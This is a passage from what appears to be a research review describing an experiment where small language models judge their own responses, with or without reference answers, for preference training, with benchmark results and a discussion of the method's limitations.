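Shi and colleagues trained the same models with and without references for the judge, which no multimodal study described here has done, but their experiment uses only text. Two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, first learned to imitate DeepSeek-V3's responses to 60,000 instructions. Each model then wrote five new responses to every instruction and judged all ten pairs of them itself, either with DeepSeek-V3's response as a reference or without a reference. Direct preference optimisation then trained each model to make the best of the five responses more likely and the worst less likely.

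| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then scores from a separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

*Results from Shi and colleagues. Both benchmarks measure how a model's responses compare with GPT-4's.*

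Using references added 2.3 to 5.6 points and made self-judging perform as well as a reward model trained on separate preference data. The smallest gain, for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error.

References also helped when they came from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3. They raised Llama's score by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The type of task may partly explain the difference between the two benchmarks. In the main experiment, references substantially improved performance on coding and maths, which are common in Arena-Hard. For Qwen, they helped less with creative tasks. Rationales about charts or geometry are more like the maths questions, which is weak evidence that references would help with them too.

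The benchmarks can't show whether references made the trained models less biased, because the benchmark scores also come from model judges (GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o). AlpacaEval corrects for length, but neither benchmark separates true detail from false. The best prompt discourages content that isn't in the reference, so a model trained on the resulting verdicts may learn to leave out correct details or, in rationales, valid shortcuts. Researchers could check this by training one model with a reference chain and another without, then having people count the valid alternative methods and the misreadings in each model's rationales.
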